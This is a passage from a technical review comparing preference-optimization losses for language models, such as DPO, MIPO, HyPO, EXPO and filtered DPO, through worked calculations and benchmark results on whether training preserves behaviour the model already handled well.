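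MIPO's smooth curve does not allow this. If a and b are single tokens, so length averaging has no effect, MIPO at β = 1 brings the weak prompt to exactly 0.7 but raises the strong one to 0.845. Even at very large β, the strong prompt stays above 0.769, because MIPO subtracts 1.204 where the reference margin is only 0.847.

HyPO also fails to correct a reference model that overrates a popular answer. If the reference model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and the target is 0.7, HyPO at β = 1 raises the probability to 0.93.

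The next table compares the other methods at the first training step. It gives the average upward push on the log-odds of a at β = 1, with labels in both directions. The settings are c = 0.25 for Constrained Preference Optimization and c = b = g = 1 for the greedy-answer penalty, Sun's best settings for Llama-3-8B.

| Loss | Weak prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ε-DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 |
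| Constrained Preference Optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| MIPO | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| HyPO | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| DPO with greedy-answer penalty | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| EXPO, supervised term only | 0.40 | 0 |

Constrained Preference Optimization pushes the policy harder than DPO does, but equally hard on both prompts, because 1/0.7 + 1/0.3 is the same in either order. If trained to its minimum, it would end at 0.68 on the weak prompt and 0.92 on the strong one, the same trade-off as DPO with a smaller β. ε-DPO is no more selective here, because it moves the policy the same distance from the reference model on both prompts.

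The greedy-answer penalty looks the most selective of the new methods partly because the example has only two possible responses, so the greedy answer has to be one of the pair. On the strong prompt the greedy answer is a, and the penalty applies when a labeller chooses b, which offsets part of DPO's excessive push towards a. In real data the greedy answer is usually a third response that nobody has compared with the other two. The penalty also has a fault on the weak prompt, where the stored greedy answer is b. Once the policy ranks a above b, a label for b triggers the penalty against b itself.

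### Starting weights on realistic pairs

With one label per pair, these losses, like DPO, have no finite minimum. How much the model changes on a well-ranked pair therefore depends on the weight of that pair's updates and on when training stops.

MIPO's starting weight follows from its formula. At the first step f equals K, so the weight is

σ(−β(K − log(1 + e^K))) = σ(β log(1 + e^−K)).

As K grows, log(1 + e^−K) approaches zero and the weight approaches 0.5. As K becomes very negative, the weight approaches 1. A badly ranked pair can therefore start with at most twice the weight of a well-ranked one. The same bound holds for HyPO in its basic form, where every correctly ranked pair starts at exactly 0.5. Compared with DPO, which starts every pair at 0.5, both methods strengthen the first update on incorrectly ranked pairs without weakening it on correctly ranked ones.

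MIPO's loss on a well-ranked pair falls as f rises above K, so it rewards moving away from the reference model, as DPO's does. Jang instead describes the reference term as preventing the policy from moving far on such pairs. DPO's starting loss is log 2, or 0.69, not 0 as Jang states, and MIPO's starting loss approaches the same value on the best-ranked pairs.

At realistic values of K, MIPO's starting weights differ by much less than a factor of two. Yang and colleagues measured a spread in whole-response margins that would be a standard deviation of about 0.23 per token for 200-token responses. Part of that spread comes from differences in length, which K largely removes, so most pairs should have K between −0.5 and 0.5. Jang recommends a β between 5 and 50, much larger than DPO's usual values because it multiplies a per-token margin.

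| K | Starting weight, β = 5 | Starting weight, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

At β = 5, the starting weight falls to 0.6 only when K reaches about 2.5, which means the chosen response's tokens are on average 12 times as probable as the rejected one's. Few pairs of fluent responses differ that much. At β = 50, K would have to reach about 4.8 for the weight to fall to 0.6. For realistic values of K, then, well-ranked pairs start with almost the same weight as badly ranked ones, and with nearly twice the weight DPO gives them.

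This happens because most pairs lie in the middle of MIPO's curve, far from the two extremes that motivate it. For K near zero, log(1 + e^K) is approximately 0.69 + K/2. SimPO subtracts a fixed target from the per-token policy margin. In this range, MIPO resembles SimPO with half of the reference margin added to the target.

The loss becomes somewhat selective later in training. The weight of a pair with K = 0.5 falls to 0.5 once its per-token margin has risen by 0.47. For a pair with K = −0.5, the rise must be 0.97. If both margins have risen by 0.3, the weights at β = 5 are 0.70 and 0.97. This agrees in direction with Jang's measurements on trained models, in which the worst-ranked pairs gained more than the best-ranked ones. But even a rise of 0.47 per token is large, since for two 200-token responses it would multiply the odds of the chosen response by about 10⁴¹.

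HyPO separates the two groups more clearly because it uses whole-response margins. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −47 has a starting weight of 0.99, and a pair at +47 has a starting weight of 0.5. The version in the main experiments of *Mitigating Mismatch* subtracts a further 10 from the policy margin on every pair, which raises the starting weight of a correctly ranked pair from 0.5 to 0.73. It also uses a model already trained with SimPO as the reference, while the policy starts from a different model. If the SimPO model's margin on a correctly ranked pair is 20 higher than the policy's, the starting weight rises to 0.95. Training then moves the policy towards the SimPO model's behaviour on that pair, so the policy would not keep its original behaviour even if it followed the reference exactly.

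Keeping the reference margin on correctly ranked pairs can also make the updates stronger than dropping it would. *Mitigating Mismatch* notes that HyPO never gives a pair less weight than a loss with no reference margin does. At β = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of +47 would start with a weight of 0.009 under the reference-free loss, because the policy already strongly favours the chosen response. HyPO gives it a starting weight of 0.5, about 55 times as high, because it trains the policy to exceed the reference margin even though that margin was already good.

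Conflicting labels change this comparison. Suppose 70% of people prefer the response that the reference model favours by 47. Under the reference-free loss, their labels push the margin up with a total weight of 0.006, while the other 30% push it down with 0.297, so training would quickly erode it. Under HyPO, the weights are 0.35 up and 0.297 down, so they nearly cancel. The reference margin therefore protects a confident, correct ranking when labellers disagree about it. When there is only one label and it agrees with the reference model, the reference margin adds an unnecessary upward push.

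## Benchmark experiments with language models

The proofs and calculations so far describe exact minima and the first training step. A real training run ends between the two, so only experiments can show how these losses change a language model. Researchers have fine-tuned small open models with each loss except E-CPOC and had another model, usually a version of GPT-4, judge the answers.

### Win rates and length control

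The most common benchmark in these experiments is AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. The model under test answers each prompt once, and GPT-4 Turbo compares that answer with one of its own. The raw win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins. Automatic judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate that adjusts for this. Unless marked as raw, the AlpacaEval scores below are length-controlled. Arena-Hard is similar but compares the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores answers to 80 tasks on a scale of 1 to 10.

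With 805 prompts, small differences in win rate are weak evidence that one model is better. If each comparison counts as an independent win or loss, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points at a win rate of 15% and 1.8 points at 50%.

### EXPO on Pythia and Llama-3

Hu and colleagues first tested EXPO on Pythia 2.8B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses for two passes, used the result as the reference model, and trained it with each loss for one more pass. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to test prompts with the responses that labellers had chosen. Models trained with either EXPO loss won more often than those trained with DPO, IPO, SimPO or KTO. Both EXPO losses also beat DPO and IPO on IMDb film reviews.

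The regression loss performed about equally well at λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The choice should matter when the loss is fully minimised, since raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 in the two-prompt example lowers the weak prompt's probability from 0.62 to 0.5. Either one pass of training ended well short of the minimum, or the win rate was too coarse to show the difference.

Hu and colleagues also measured variety, which relates more closely to their theory. They drew 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, higher entropy means less predictable text. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap, so a lower score means more variety. The last two columns give the shares of distinct words and distinct two-word sequences.

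| Loss | Entropy per token | Self-BLEU | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| EXPO, compositional | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| EXPO, regression | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.33 |

EXPO's output was more varied than DPO's on every measure. But the comparison leaves out the reference model, so we can't tell whether either method preserved that model's variety.

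The larger test used a version of Llama-3-8B already fine-tuned on conversations, with UltraFeedback as the preference data.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.04 | 6.33 |
| IPO | 13.31 | 11.16 |
| DPO | 16.71 | 14.62 |
| EXPO, regression | 20.32 | 14.64 |

EXPO and DPO won equally often before the length adjustment, so EXPO's 3.6-point lead comes entirely from that adjustment. This suggests that EXPO's answers were shorter and about as appealing, which is useful but not evidence of preservation. Hu and colleagues took the DPO and IPO settings from the SimPO paper but used a different batch size, and they warn that their scores may not be comparable with earlier work. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, DPO scored 24.3, higher than EXPO did here, with the same kind of starting model and the same preference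 dataset.

### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The table gives length-controlled win rates for five of the newer methods on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. Each row comes from one paper's comparison.

| New method | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPO, UltraFeedback responses | not given | 25.09 | not given | 34.14 |
| MIPO, Llama-3 responses | not given | 40.3 | 44.7 | 43.62 |
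| ε-DPO | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| HyPO | not given | 40.9 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Greedy-answer penalty | not given | 41.84 | 44.01 | 46.35 |
| Constrained Preference Optimization | 13.47 | 25.09 | 25.91 | 26.57 |

Every new method beats DPO by 1.5 to 9.1 points. But DPO's score varies by almost 17 points across rows, far more than any of these gains. Even the starting model, a public checkpoint that needs no further training, scored 26.0 in Lee and colleagues' comparison and 13.47 in Yang and colleagues'. The training loss can't explain that difference, so it must come from how the two groups generated or judged the answers. Scores from different papers therefore can't be used to rank these methods.

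Training data also matters more than the loss. Jang first trained on the standard UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses come from several other models, and MIPO beat DPO by 9 points. Jang then used pairs that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written itself. With these data, DPO scored 15 points higher, MIPO's lead over DPO shrank to 3.3 points, and SimPO beat MIPO by 1.1 points. Without length control, MIPO and SimPO were almost level, at 40.74 and 40.5.

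On Mistral-7B, MIPO scored 22.02, compared with 21.4 for SimPO and 15.1 for DPO. But SimPO had a higher raw win rate than MIPO, 20.8 against 17.50. MIPO led on MT-Bench in every setting, by 0.02 to 0.20 points out of 10. The near-tie with SimPO is unsurprising because the two losses are similar on typical pairs. SimPO uses no reference model, so much of MIPO's gain over DPO probably comes from something it shares with SimPO, such as averaging over tokens.

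ε-DPO's results also depend on the benchmark. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, 35.6 to 32.1, but lost on Arena-Hard, 17.2 to 21.0, where DPO scored 16.3. A separate experiment by Lee and colleagues is more relevant to preservation. They trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's data at four values of β, and plotted each model's win rate against its KL divergence from the reference model. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also performed better at a given divergence than TR-DPO, a method that keeps updating the reference model during training. Winning more often for the same divergence is a real advantage, but the divergence is an average over prompts and could still be concentrated on prompts the model already handled well.

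Sun also tested the greedy-answer penalty on Gemma-2-9B, where it scored 78.22, against 66.90 for DPO and 74.90 for the best competing method. Sun compared hyperparameter settings using the same AlpacaEval scores reported in the main results, which favours whichever method had more settings tried. On Llama-3, the fifth-best setting scored 43.52, slightly below SimPO.

Sun's ablation also doesn't test whether applying the penalty selectively helps. All four weightings it compares apply the penalty only when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The best, which makes the penalty proportional to the error, beat a constant weight by 1.2 points. A run that penalised the greedy answer on every prompt would show whether the restriction helps.

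Constrained Preference Optimization had the smallest lead on AlpacaEval 2 but did better on Arena-Hard, with 32.6 against 28.9 for DPO and 30.0 for SimPO. Its 90% confidence interval overlaps SimPO's and is just above DPO's. The results depend heavily on c, the strength of the method's extra term. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the AlpacaEval score was 26.3 at c = 0.15, 32.6 at c = 0.2 and 34.0 at c = 0.25. In the main results, which also use c = 0.25, an older judge gave 26.57. The answers in the two evaluations also differed in average length, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap.

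Each paper obtained its baseline results differently. Lee and colleagues copied most of theirs from the SimPO paper. Jang trained DPO and SimPO but used published scores where those were higher, which favors the baselines but mixes results from different set-ups. *Mitigating Mismatch* tuned the methods more evenly, trying two learning rates and two values of β for each and choosing by validation loss.

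### The sources of HyPO's gain

*Mitigating Mismatch* reports that HyPO improved on DPO by 41.2% on average. This is the mean of twelve relative gains, one for each of three scores in four settings. The table gives the absolute scores for those settings, followed by the results of three further tests.

| Setting | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, HyPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, HyPO | Mean relative gain |
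|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 32.8 | 7.9 | 13.9 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 25.2 | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 34.7 | 23.0 | 33.5 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9 | 49.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 15% |
| HelpSteer2 data | 16.2 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 60% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 50.4 | 55.7 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.9 | 38.0 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 33% |

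The last column also includes the raw AlpacaEval win rate. The 41.2% relative gain corresponds to an average gain of 8.9 points. Relative gains look largest where DPO scored lowest, so a rise from 7.9 to 13.9 on Arena-Hard counts as 76%. The gain was smallest, at 11%, on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the largest model tested. Even the newest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, dates from 2024. Current models are much stronger and have more good behaviour to preserve, so these results are weak evidence about them.

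HyPO's rule of replacing negative reference margins with zero produced only about half of its gain over DPO. The rest came from two additions in the main runs, a SimPO-trained reference model and an extra margin of 10. Removing both on Llama-3 lowered the average of four AlpacaEval scores by 4.2 points, which left HyPO 4.7 points ahead of DPO. On the base model, HyPO without the additions scored 28.8, above DPO's 24.3 but below SimPO's 30.7. The ablation has no run of DPO with the SimPO-trained reference model, so it doesn't show how much DPO would have gained from it.

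In the cleanest comparison, DPO and plain HyPO started from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint and used identical settings. HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons between their answers. It also ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, against 55.9% for DPO. Adding a term to DPO that trained the model to imitate the chosen responses raised DPO's ranking accuracy only to 56.3%, so training harder on good answers does not fully explain HyPO's advantage.

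The exact shape of HyPO's rule made little difference. The smooth version scored 48.3 at α = 1 and 49.6 at α = 100. Whole-response margins are often in the tens, so most pairs lie far from zero, where the smooth and hard versions agree.

Yang and colleagues independently tested plain HyPO's formula by using it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline for their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the HyPO-trained model scored 23.86, about 10 points below their method. They did not compare it with ordinary DPO, so the result does not show whether HyPO's change to DPO helped or hurt.

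### Mathematics and other tasks

Chat benchmarks can miss damage to other abilities, so *Mitigating Mismatch* includes six further tests, covering exam knowledge, science questions, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. The table gives the scores on the mathematics test (GSM8K) and the average over all six.

| Setting | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, HyPO | Average, start | Average, HyPO |
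|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 34.6 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 | 59.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 50.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 74.8 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 61.6 | 62.8 |

HyPO raised the average score but lowered the mathematics score in every setting. The 0.6-point drop on the Llama-3 base model is within sampling error, but the 4.5-point drop on the instruct model is not. The instruct model was already good at mathematics, and DPO lowered its score by only 1.3 points. The averages still rose because of large gains on other tests, such as 9.2 points on truthfulness and 8.0 on science questions for the instruct model.

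The model improved where it had been weak and got worse where it had been strong, which is the pattern a selective method should avoid. *Mitigating Mismatch* nonetheless concludes that HyPO avoids additional degradation on these tasks. The preference data may have contained too little mathematics to protect that ability. If so, the loss came from interference through shared weights, which a rule about individual preference pairs does not address.

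Yang and colleagues also tested on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. The model trained with Constrained Preference Optimization passed the strict version of the check on 35.12% of prompts, compared with 34.01% for DPO and 32.35% for the starting model. Its lead over DPO is six prompts out of 541.

### Training from a corrupted reference model

Most of these experiments compare losses on whatever reference model is available, but Yang and colleagues varied the reference model's quality. They made three worse reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate the rejected responses in 20%, 30% or 40% of their preference data. They then trained each one with DPO and with Constrained Preference Optimization on the rest of the data, leaving its labels unchanged.

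The corruption shifted the reference margins as intended, raising the share of pairs that violated their inequality from 45.5% for the original model to between 52.9% and 60.0%. GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

| Data used for corruption | Pairs violating the inequality | DPO | Constrained Preference Optimization | DPO, raw | Constrained Preference Optimization, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
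| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23 | 27.60 | 16.82 | 22.47 |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48 | 27.35 | 14.99 | 22.91 |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98 | 24.34 | 15.43 | 20.54 |

Within each row, both methods started from the same damaged model and used the same data and judge. The gaps of 8 to 12 points are therefore good evidence that Constrained Preference Optimization, at these settings, recovers better than DPO from a bad reference model. These gaps are much larger than its 1.5-point lead over DPO in the main experiment, but that comparison is uncertain because the two experiments used different judges.

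Yang and colleagues also tracked the share of training pairs in their "undesirable solution space", where the policy ranks a pair wrongly but less badly than the reference model did. The share rose early in training under both methods, then fell quickly under Constrained Preference Optimization. Under DPO, many pairs stayed just short of a correct ranking, which matches the earlier finding that DPO is slow to correct wrongly ranked pairs.

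Comparisons between rows are less informative because, as the corrupted share grows, the reference model gets worse and the clean training data also shrink from 80% of the dataset to 60%. DPO's score is slightly higher at 40% corruption than at 30%. Between 20% and 40%, it falls by 1.3 points, while the score for Constrained Preference Optimization falls by 3.3. The results include no DPO run from an undamaged model under the same judge, so the total effect of corruption on DPO is unknown.

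The experiment also does not separate the reference model's two roles, since the damaged model is both the starting point for training and the fixed model in the loss. DPO could do badly because its loss compares the policy with a bad reference, or because its updates are too weak to move the policy far from a bad start. Starting from the damaged model but using the original model as the reference in the loss would help distinguish these explanations.

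A stronger push on every pair could produce the same result. In the two-prompt example, Constrained Preference Optimization pushed harder than DPO, but it pushed equally hard on the strong and weak prompts. The corruption stage used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times the rate Hu and colleagues used for DPO on Llama-3. After damage on that scale, a method that moves the policy faster has an advantage whether or not it is selective. DPO with a smaller β would be a useful control, because a smaller β makes the updates fade more slowly.

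Testing whether training preserves a model's good answers requires a different experiment. Because the model was fine-tuned on rejected responses from across the dataset, the experimenters can't identify a group of prompts on which its answers were undamaged. If they had corrupted only its answers about cooking, for example, they could have checked whether training repaired those answers and left the rest alone.

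### Why a higher average can hide the damage

The two-prompt example shows how little an average win rate reveals. Suppose again that judges prefer response a 70% of the time on both prompts and split ties evenly. If training changes the probability of a from p to q, the new policy's win rate against the reference model on that prompt is

0.5 + 0.2 × (q − p).

The average over the two prompts therefore depends only on the total change in probability, not on how that change is split between them. The table gives the probability of a on each prompt, and the average, under several policies.

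| Policy | Weak prompt | Strong prompt | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Improves only the weak prompt | 0.60 | 0.70 | 53% |
| Changes only the strong prompt | 0.30 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Changes both equally | 0.45 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Matches the target on both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 54% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 56% |

Three of these policies have the same average, although one is perfectly selective and another changes nothing on the weak prompt. DPO also scores higher than the policy that matches the target on both prompts, because its unwanted change on the strong prompt raises its win rate. Using GPT-4 as the opponent instead of the reference model would not alter this ranking, since the win rate against any fixed opponent rises with q in the same way. A single judge model with a consistent preference would make the problem worse. If it always preferred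 a, the averages in the last two rows would be 60% and about 66%.

This complicates the case for EXPO. In theory, EXPO should have a lower win rate than DPO on strong prompts, because it keeps the less popular answers that DPO suppresses. If EXPO worked as the proofs describe, its higher benchmark scores would have to come from the weak prompts, or from something unrelated to preservation, such as shorter answers.

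## Experiments on leaving out prompts the model already handles

A developer can also keep an ordinary loss and train only on prompts where the model fails. This filtering removes pairs from the dataset, whereas HyPO and MIPO keep them and change their weights. The developer needs a reliable way to find the prompts the model handles well, and must assume that its behaviour on those prompts will stay the same once they are removed.

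### Filtered DPO

In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) compare each chosen response with an answer from the model in training. They first fit a reward model to the preference data. At the start of every pass through the data, the model in training writes one answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores both that answer and the chosen response. If the model's own answer scores higher, filtered DPO (fDPO) drops the pair for the rest of training. Ordinary DPO then runs on the remaining pairs.

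Morimura and colleagues use the filter because DPO raises the probability of the chosen response even when that response is poor. Since probabilities sum to one, this makes better answers less likely. They worry less about good responses labeled "rejected", since a model usually has many other good answers available, so their filter ignores the rejected response.

The fDPO experiments used pairs of known quality, built from the answers of Pythia 1.4B. For the low-quality half of the prompts, the model wrote two answers, and a separate reward model picked the better one as the chosen response. For the high-quality half, the model wrote 16 answers and the best became the chosen response. fDPO trained on this mixture did about as well as DPO trained only on high-quality pairs. This may be because fDPO filters out more of the low-quality pairs. If the scores were perfect, a fresh answer from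 the same model would beat the better of two earlier answers one time in three, but the best of 16 only one time in 17, so the first check would drop about 33% of the low-quality pairs and 6% of the high-quality ones.

A second test used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's data, but replaced three-quarters of the original responses with the model's own answers. GPT-4o compared the trained models with the model they started from. fDPO won 62.8% of its comparisons on helpfulness and 94.4% on harmlessness, while DPO won 54.3% and 89.1%. These are averages over three runs of a small model, and they do not show what happened on prompts where the starting model was already good.

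The two-prompt example, with its 70% preference for a, suggests that results on such prompts could be worse. If the reward model scores a above b, the filter always keeps a label for a, because no answer scores higher, but it keeps a label for b only if the policy also answers b. The table shows the effect of one check followed by DPO at β = 1, calculated from the formulas.

| Prompt | Pairs dropped | Share of remaining labels for a | Probability of a, DPO | Probability of a, fDPO |
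|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Strong | 21% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The filter drops more pairs on the strong prompt, as intended, but every pair it drops there is labeled for b. Without these labels, DPO pushes the model further from the 70% rate it already matched, so fDPO is worse than DPO at preserving a spread of answers here.

### Whether hard pairs help or hurt

Two studies from 2025 select preference pairs by difficulty and give opposite advice. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* calls a pair difficult if it has a high validation loss, which is the loss of a model that wasn't trained on that pair. Training on these pairs made alignment worse, so the paper's method, Selective DPO, removes them. Difficulty depends on the model's capacity, and larger models could benefit from harder pairs.

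*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps only the hardest preference pairs. It measures difficulty by DPO's implicit reward gap, which is β times the difference between the policy margin and the reference margin, and treats the pairs with the smallest gaps as the hardest. This selection beat other selection methods on several datasets and worked best when it kept only 10–15% of the data.

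DPO's loss is −log σ(gap), so a smaller gap means a larger loss. If both studies measured this loss with the same models, the pairs that one method keeps first would be the ones the other drops first. Part of the disagreement could arise because training benefits from close calls but suffers from pairs with much larger losses. A gap of zero gives a loss of 0.69 and often indicates a close call, while a gap of −3 gives a loss of 3.05 and may indicate a wrong label or a preference the model is too small to learn. The models' capacities may also explain some of the disagreement.

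However, neither measure identifies strong prompts. When DPO reaches its minimum in the two-prompt example, the gap is 0.85 for every label for a and −0.85 for every label for b, regardless of how good the reference model was. Removing high-loss pairs would therefore remove the labels for b on both prompts, and keeping only the pairs with the smallest gaps would keep only the labels for b. Either rule would change the preference rate in the data.

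Studies of data selection also need a random subset for comparison. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) included one in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure and trained on the 15,607 with the highest scores. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for a random subset of the same size and 69.5% for the full set. In another configuration, changing only the random seed moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points. The study used supervised fine-tuning examples rather than preference pairs, but a selection method for either kind of data needs to beat a random subset by more than the variation between seeds.

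### Groups of answers with equal rewards

Some reinforcement learning methods skip well-handled prompts without a separate filter. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to one prompt and a reward function scores them. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a checker scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, and each group has eight answers.

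| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens when all eight answers are wrong, even though the model most needs to improve on those prompts. GRPO's reward gradient therefore comes from prompts where some but not all of the answers are correct.

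Whether GRPO skips a prompt also depends on chance. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, all eight answers are correct in 43% of groups, rising to 92% of groups if it answers correctly 99% of the time. A prompt the model handles well therefore still produces an occasional update, aimed mainly at the rare wrong answer.

Dynamic sampling, part of a 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO, discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, then draws more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups had no reward gradient, so this mainly changes the size of each update. If half the groups in a batch have only correct answers, averaging over the whole batch halves the reward gradient, and refilling the batch restores it. If the objective includes a KL penalty, discarding the group for a strong prompt also removes the penalty's pull back towards the reference model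 once the policy has drifted on that prompt.

Equal rewards show only that the answers got the same score. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in AI training jobs, using a checker that gives partial credit. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct solutions raised the score on the hard test set from 0.309 to 0.828. They then ran 60 steps of GRPO with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty.

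GRPO caused no loss in score (0.00) on tasks that the fine-tuned model already solved perfectly, but it left most other tasks unchanged too. Scores differed on only 17 of the 200 hard tasks, and the gain on the main comparison was 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51. Sagtani and Garg suggest that repeated mistakes left GRPO little to learn from. Of the 160 hard tasks that still had room for improvement before GRPO, 95 had three sampled answers with identical scores. Because so few scores changed, the run is weak evidence that GRPO can improve results on prompts the model handles poorly while preserving them on prompts it handles well.

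Whether the zero-advantage rule protects a prompt also depends on the reward. The rule can protect a prompt whose answers are all correct, but it does not protect a correct spread of opinions. On the drink prompt, for example, the reference model suggests coffee, tea and cocoa at the right rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If coffee gets the highest reward and cocoa the lowest, all eight answers get the same reward in only 1.7% of groups, and GRPO would push the policy towards coffee in nearly every group.

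### Changes on prompts left out of training

Because prompts share weights, the answers to a prompt can change even when it is left out of training. Training on only the weak prompt in the two-prompt example shows this effect. In the simplest network, training adjusts one number, the shared bias towards a that was described earlier. A more flexible network also has a separate number for each prompt. The table compares training on the weak prompt alone with training that includes replay, meaning the reference model's own answers to the strong prompt, given equal weight. The figures are calculated for EXPO's supervised term, assuming that every adjustable number starts at zero and has the same learning rate.

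| Adjustable numbers | Training data | Weak prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| One shared | Weak prompt | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| One shared | Weak prompt and replay | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| One shared, one per prompt | Weak prompt | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| One shared, one per prompt | Weak prompt and replay | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When both prompts share a single number, leaving out the strong prompt gives the same result as DPO at β = 0.5, which trains on both. The flexible network could treat the prompts separately, but nothing in the weak prompt's data requires it to, so half of the change still carries over to the strong prompt. Replay supplies the missing information, but it works fully only if the network can distinguish the prompts. Otherwise, improving the weak prompt more means preserving the strong one less.

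Fine-tuning also changes how real models behave outside their training data. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested models in other languages after fine-tuning them on Arabic with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the network. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the answer probabilities became more spread out in every language tested. Entropy rose by 1.05 in Amharic and 0.80 in Maltese, while the probability of the correct answer barely changed. Accuracy gains were close to zero, so testing accuracy alone would have missed most of this change.

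Fine-tuning can disturb a behaviour even when the data has no relevant content. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the probabilities that models assigned to particular animals during fine-tuning on data generated without a preference for any of them. The probabilities still shifted, in no consistent direction. Those that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 across 40 traits in one setting and 0.87 across 60 in another. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since the same small change in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.01. Even so, a behaviour the model already shows often can be among the least stable in absolute terms.

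### Replaying old data and old answers

Replay can use the model's earlier training data or its own earlier answers. Training on the old model's answers is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. The unsupervised term in EXPO's compositional loss does this.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that replay can also help with the new task. In its experiments on web agents (models that carry out tasks on websites), performance peaked at an intermediate fraction of replayed data. Tuning weight decay without replay improved the result by less than 2%. These scores measure the new skill, not how much of its old behaviour the model kept.

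*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with training on failures. An AI agent collects a deployed model's mistakes, builds corrective examples and retrains the model. If the model has already had task-specific training, the agent replays 10–20% of that earlier data. The system then tests the retrained model on prompts that the old model answered correctly, and rejects the update if more than two of the new answers are wrong.

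In a controlled test on school mathematics, this system scored 86.2% on clean questions. Retraining on all the logged data, including corrupted questions, gave 76.9%, and training only on clean data gave 82.5%. The system also filtered the data and built new examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replay. In a separate exploratory run on programming problems, training on the model's own correct solutions gave 96.9%, and adding solutions from GPT-4.1 lowered this to 94.5%. That favours the model's own solutions, but the difference is only about four problems out of 164.

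Kirouane and Petrocheilos included 5,211 English replay examples in their Greek training corpus to prevent forgetting. After fine-tuning, their Qwen model averaged 85.2% on five English tests, compared with 85.1% before. The average for NemotronH, trained in the same way, fell from 78.4% to 76.4%. Its score fell by 9.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but rose by 5.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so the replay examples evidently did not preserve every ability. Their effect is also uncertain, because the corpus contained other English examples and no run omitted the replay examples.

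### On-policy training and forgetting

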